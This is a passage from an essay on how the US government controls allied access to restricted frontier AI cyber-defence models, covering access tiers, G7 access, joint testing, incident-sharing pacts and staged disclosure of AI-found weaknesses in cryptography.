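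The scheme survived as an American programme for choosing who gets new models early. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration, rather than the developers, now decided which companies got early access. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their partner lists.

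The two accounts can be reconciled. A developer may be free to refuse to take part but afraid to do so when an export order has just shut down a rival's product worldwide. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners in June, at the administration's request.

How officials choose the members is still unclear. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would begin to use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that it was still unpublished. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after in corporate America. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a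 US free speech organisation, complained in Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations* that nobody knows how the government picks companies or why it excludes the rest.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because an attacker could learn from them what a model can do. This reasoning does not apply to the admission criteria. A water company that knew the criteria could prepare an application and, if the government turned it down, find out why.

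### Who can use them now

Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered its newer restricted models, beginning with Mythos 5.1, in three tiers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the criteria for access.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating intrusions, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals, including most infrastructure operators | Two days |
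| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None; reviewed together with the US government |

The published rules contain no nationality condition, so a water company in Lyon can apply for Defense Access on the same terms as one in Ohio. Either company has to prove its identity, describe its security work and protect its accounts. The login requirements become stricter on 15 December, and a small utility without security staff may struggle to meet them. Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing members to the top tier, but running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a company for that tier.

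A small operator may not need its own account, because Anthropic can approve a security company to use the model on customers' behalf. The security company's staff review the results, and the customer sees only the finished report. In August, Anthropic also gave defenders access to some of Mythos 5's abilities through security partners, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

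It is harder to say which governments have access, because neither the developers nor the US government publishes a list.

| G7 member | Reported access to restricted models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | More than 100 approved organisations (Mythos 5); the NSA was testing Mythos in April |
| United Kingdom | OpenAI began vetting the government for GPT-5.4-Cyber in April |
| Canada | The same vetting; organisations on the reported Glasswing list |
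| Japan | The finance minister announced access to Mythos in May; organisations on the reported Glasswing list |
| France, Germany, Italy | Organisations on the reported Glasswing list |
| European Union | The Commission had GPT-5.5-Cyber by 1 July and was still seeking Mythos |

The entries on OpenAI's vetting and the NSA come from Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). The Japanese entry is the least certain. Japan Today's *Japan's Megabanks Get Anthropic's Claude Mythos After US Treasury Brokers Sovereign Access* reports that the minister expected access within two weeks and that three large banks would be among the first users, but this announcement does not prove that anyone received access.

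The Glasswing list has a similar problem. The Financial Times named 14 countries in early June, and Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) adds that NATO and ENISA were among the chosen organisations. IDM reports that Anthropic declined to confirm the countries. Two weeks later Reuters wrote that the EU was still seeking access. Business Today and Reuters could both be right if ENISA had been given a place but had not completed the security checks when the order of 12 June halted the process. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to expand access to foreign partners. These partners' move to the top tier in October suggests that many have access again, though it does not show which.

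### The American case and the allies' case

The American government has a serious reason to keep control over access. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release, and only the American government can compel the company to act. If a hostile intelligence service gained access through a careless partner abroad, Washington could not inspect that partner's computers or punish its staff. The executive order also aims to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Every foreign account gives a competitor another way to collect the model's answers and train a copy on them.

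President Trump added a less defensive argument in an interview that Axios quotes, saying that the United States is "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe is losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs. On this view, allies earn access by helping America win, and they have little reason to complain that they don't own models they didn't build.

The other members' case rests on what happened in June, when customers around the world lost access to two models in one evening and waited 19 days to get the public one back, because of a decision their governments had no part in. A bank that relied on such a model for patching would have had to return to slower methods without notice. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European frustration that Washington decides which allies can use the models that are best at hacking.

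Allies without access to a restricted model still get part of the benefit, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw, its users in Milan get the fix too. This doesn't protect software that only one country uses. If Italian hospitals share a records program that no American company has heard of, nobody with a restricted model is likely to search it for flaws, but an attacker with an equivalent model might.

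Both cases have merit, and they conflict mainly over who should decide. In June, Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. Such a process would also benefit allies. A published rule requiring, say, a week's notice before access ended, except in an emergency, would reduce US control only slightly and remove much of the allies' fear of a sudden cut-off.

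### Reducing the dependence

A second American supplier protects a buyer if one company has an outage, but not if the US government restricts models from both. The EU had OpenAI's cyber model while it waited for Anthropic's, but the US government restricted both companies' models in the same month.

The alternatives are to build models at home or to run models that nobody can withdraw. Bitter (2026) writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that members have directed hundreds of billions of dollars to programmes for technological independence, including the EU's InvestAI, France's PROQCIMA and Britain's ProQure. That sum overstates their spending on frontier AI, because some of it goes to other technologies, such as the quantum computers PROQCIMA funds. France also invited AI companies from every G7 country to Evian, which Bitter reads as a sign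 that no member wants to depend on the United States.

A government that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever Washington decides. But the model would be some months behind the frontier, and the government might have to rely on a Chinese one, in which nobody can rule out a backdoor. A model that is half a year behind may still be good enough to search a hospital's old software for vulnerabilities.

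The members also still cooperate with Washington. In June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of AI technology and critical minerals. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that in November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments will work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't".

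### What governments can share without sharing the model

A government may want access for several reasons, and some of them have substitutes.

| What the government needs | Possible substitute for access | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| To know how dangerous a new model is | Joint testing | Finds no flaws in the country's own software |
| To patch software that many countries use | Private warning before publication | Somebody else chooses what to search |
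| To know that an attack or accident has begun | Incident alerts | Come only after the harm has started |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the natural place for joint testing. Its founding members in 2024 included Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the United States and the European Union. Several institutes could test the same model with the same tasks and computing budget, and compare results. If Japan's institute found a way round the safeguards in Japanese that the others had missed when testing in English, they would all learn of it from the same exercise.

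Testing also depends on American consent. In late September the White House asked developers to stop giving Britain's AISI their new models, arguing that these were American companies and that the United States should check the models first. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited AISI's work on Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The administration had reversed the decision by 11 October, about two weeks after the request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported. Britain is one of America's closest allies and has one of the most experienced testing institutes in the world. Smaller members of the network would have had less influence.

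Private warning means telling a program's maker, and perhaps its most important users, about a flaw before telling the public. The United States built a centre for this in July. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws, ranks them and passes repair instructions to defenders. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury Department. The announcement mentions federal agencies, American infrastructure companies and open-source programmers, but gives allied governments no role. Allied governments benefit when a patch comes out, but until then the clearinghouse holds a list of unpatched flaws in software that their hospitals and banks may be running.

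In April, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details of flaws that had no patch yet, and promised to reveal the details after a fix. Anyone can then hash the revealed text and confirm that Anthropic had written it by April. Until then, the hash is no use as a warning because it does not reveal the flaw.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

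The companies' signatures may matter more than the lack of an American one, since OpenAI can alert Paris without a treaty. But it is doubtful that OpenAI would do so against Washington's wishes, because in September the developers gave way to what was only a request. The promise also sets no deadline, so even a delay like the one in the Medicare case would not clearly break it.

### The cryptography findings

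A harder case of disclosure arose in December, after OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret, and had told the US government. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

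Researchers usually report a software flaw privately to the program's maker, who can patch it. This works badly for a weakness in an encryption method, because thousands of companies have to replace the method in every product that uses it, from bank cards to satellites, and they cannot all keep the weakness secret. Spies can also copy encrypted files now and read them once an attack works.

A rule that the mathematician Michele Mosca proposed for quantum computers fits this case too. For data that an organisation encrypts just before it changes methods:

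years exposed = years the data must stay secret + years needed to change methods − years until an attack works, but never less than zero.

Telling people about a weakness in encryption can be urgent even when there is no immediate threat. Suppose patients' records must stay secret for ten years, hospitals need five years to change their encryption, and a practical attack is eight years away. If hospitals start now, the last records encrypted the old way will be exposed for seven years. If French hospitals hear about the weakness a year after American ones, their records will be exposed for eight.

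The NSA has a reasonable argument for secrecy, since merely naming the affected method would tell other governments and criminals where to point their own models. But the agency also intercepts foreign communications, so allies cannot be sure that it would promptly tell them about a weakness it might use. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Rival models have caught up quickly, which supports her argument. Secrecy is therefore worthwhile only if defenders use the time it gives them to change their encryption.

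They could do so in stages:

| Stage | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few named specialists in each G7 cybersecurity agency | The affected method and how soon an attack might be practical |
| 2 | Standards bodies and makers of browsers, operating systems and payment technology | Which method to drop, and what to use instead |
| 3 | Everyone | The full mathematics, once the most important systems have changed |

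Each stage increases the chance of a leak, so the first two should reveal as little of the attack as possible. Specialists who cannot see the attack may doubt that the change is worth making, and at least a few specialists outside the United States would have to check the mathematics.

The Paris Call would probably not require any of this, because a research finding is not an incident. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group is better placed, since its members already coordinate the move to post-quantum encryption. The United States, the only member government known to have the findings, chairs the group from January, so the other six will have to ask the chair for them.
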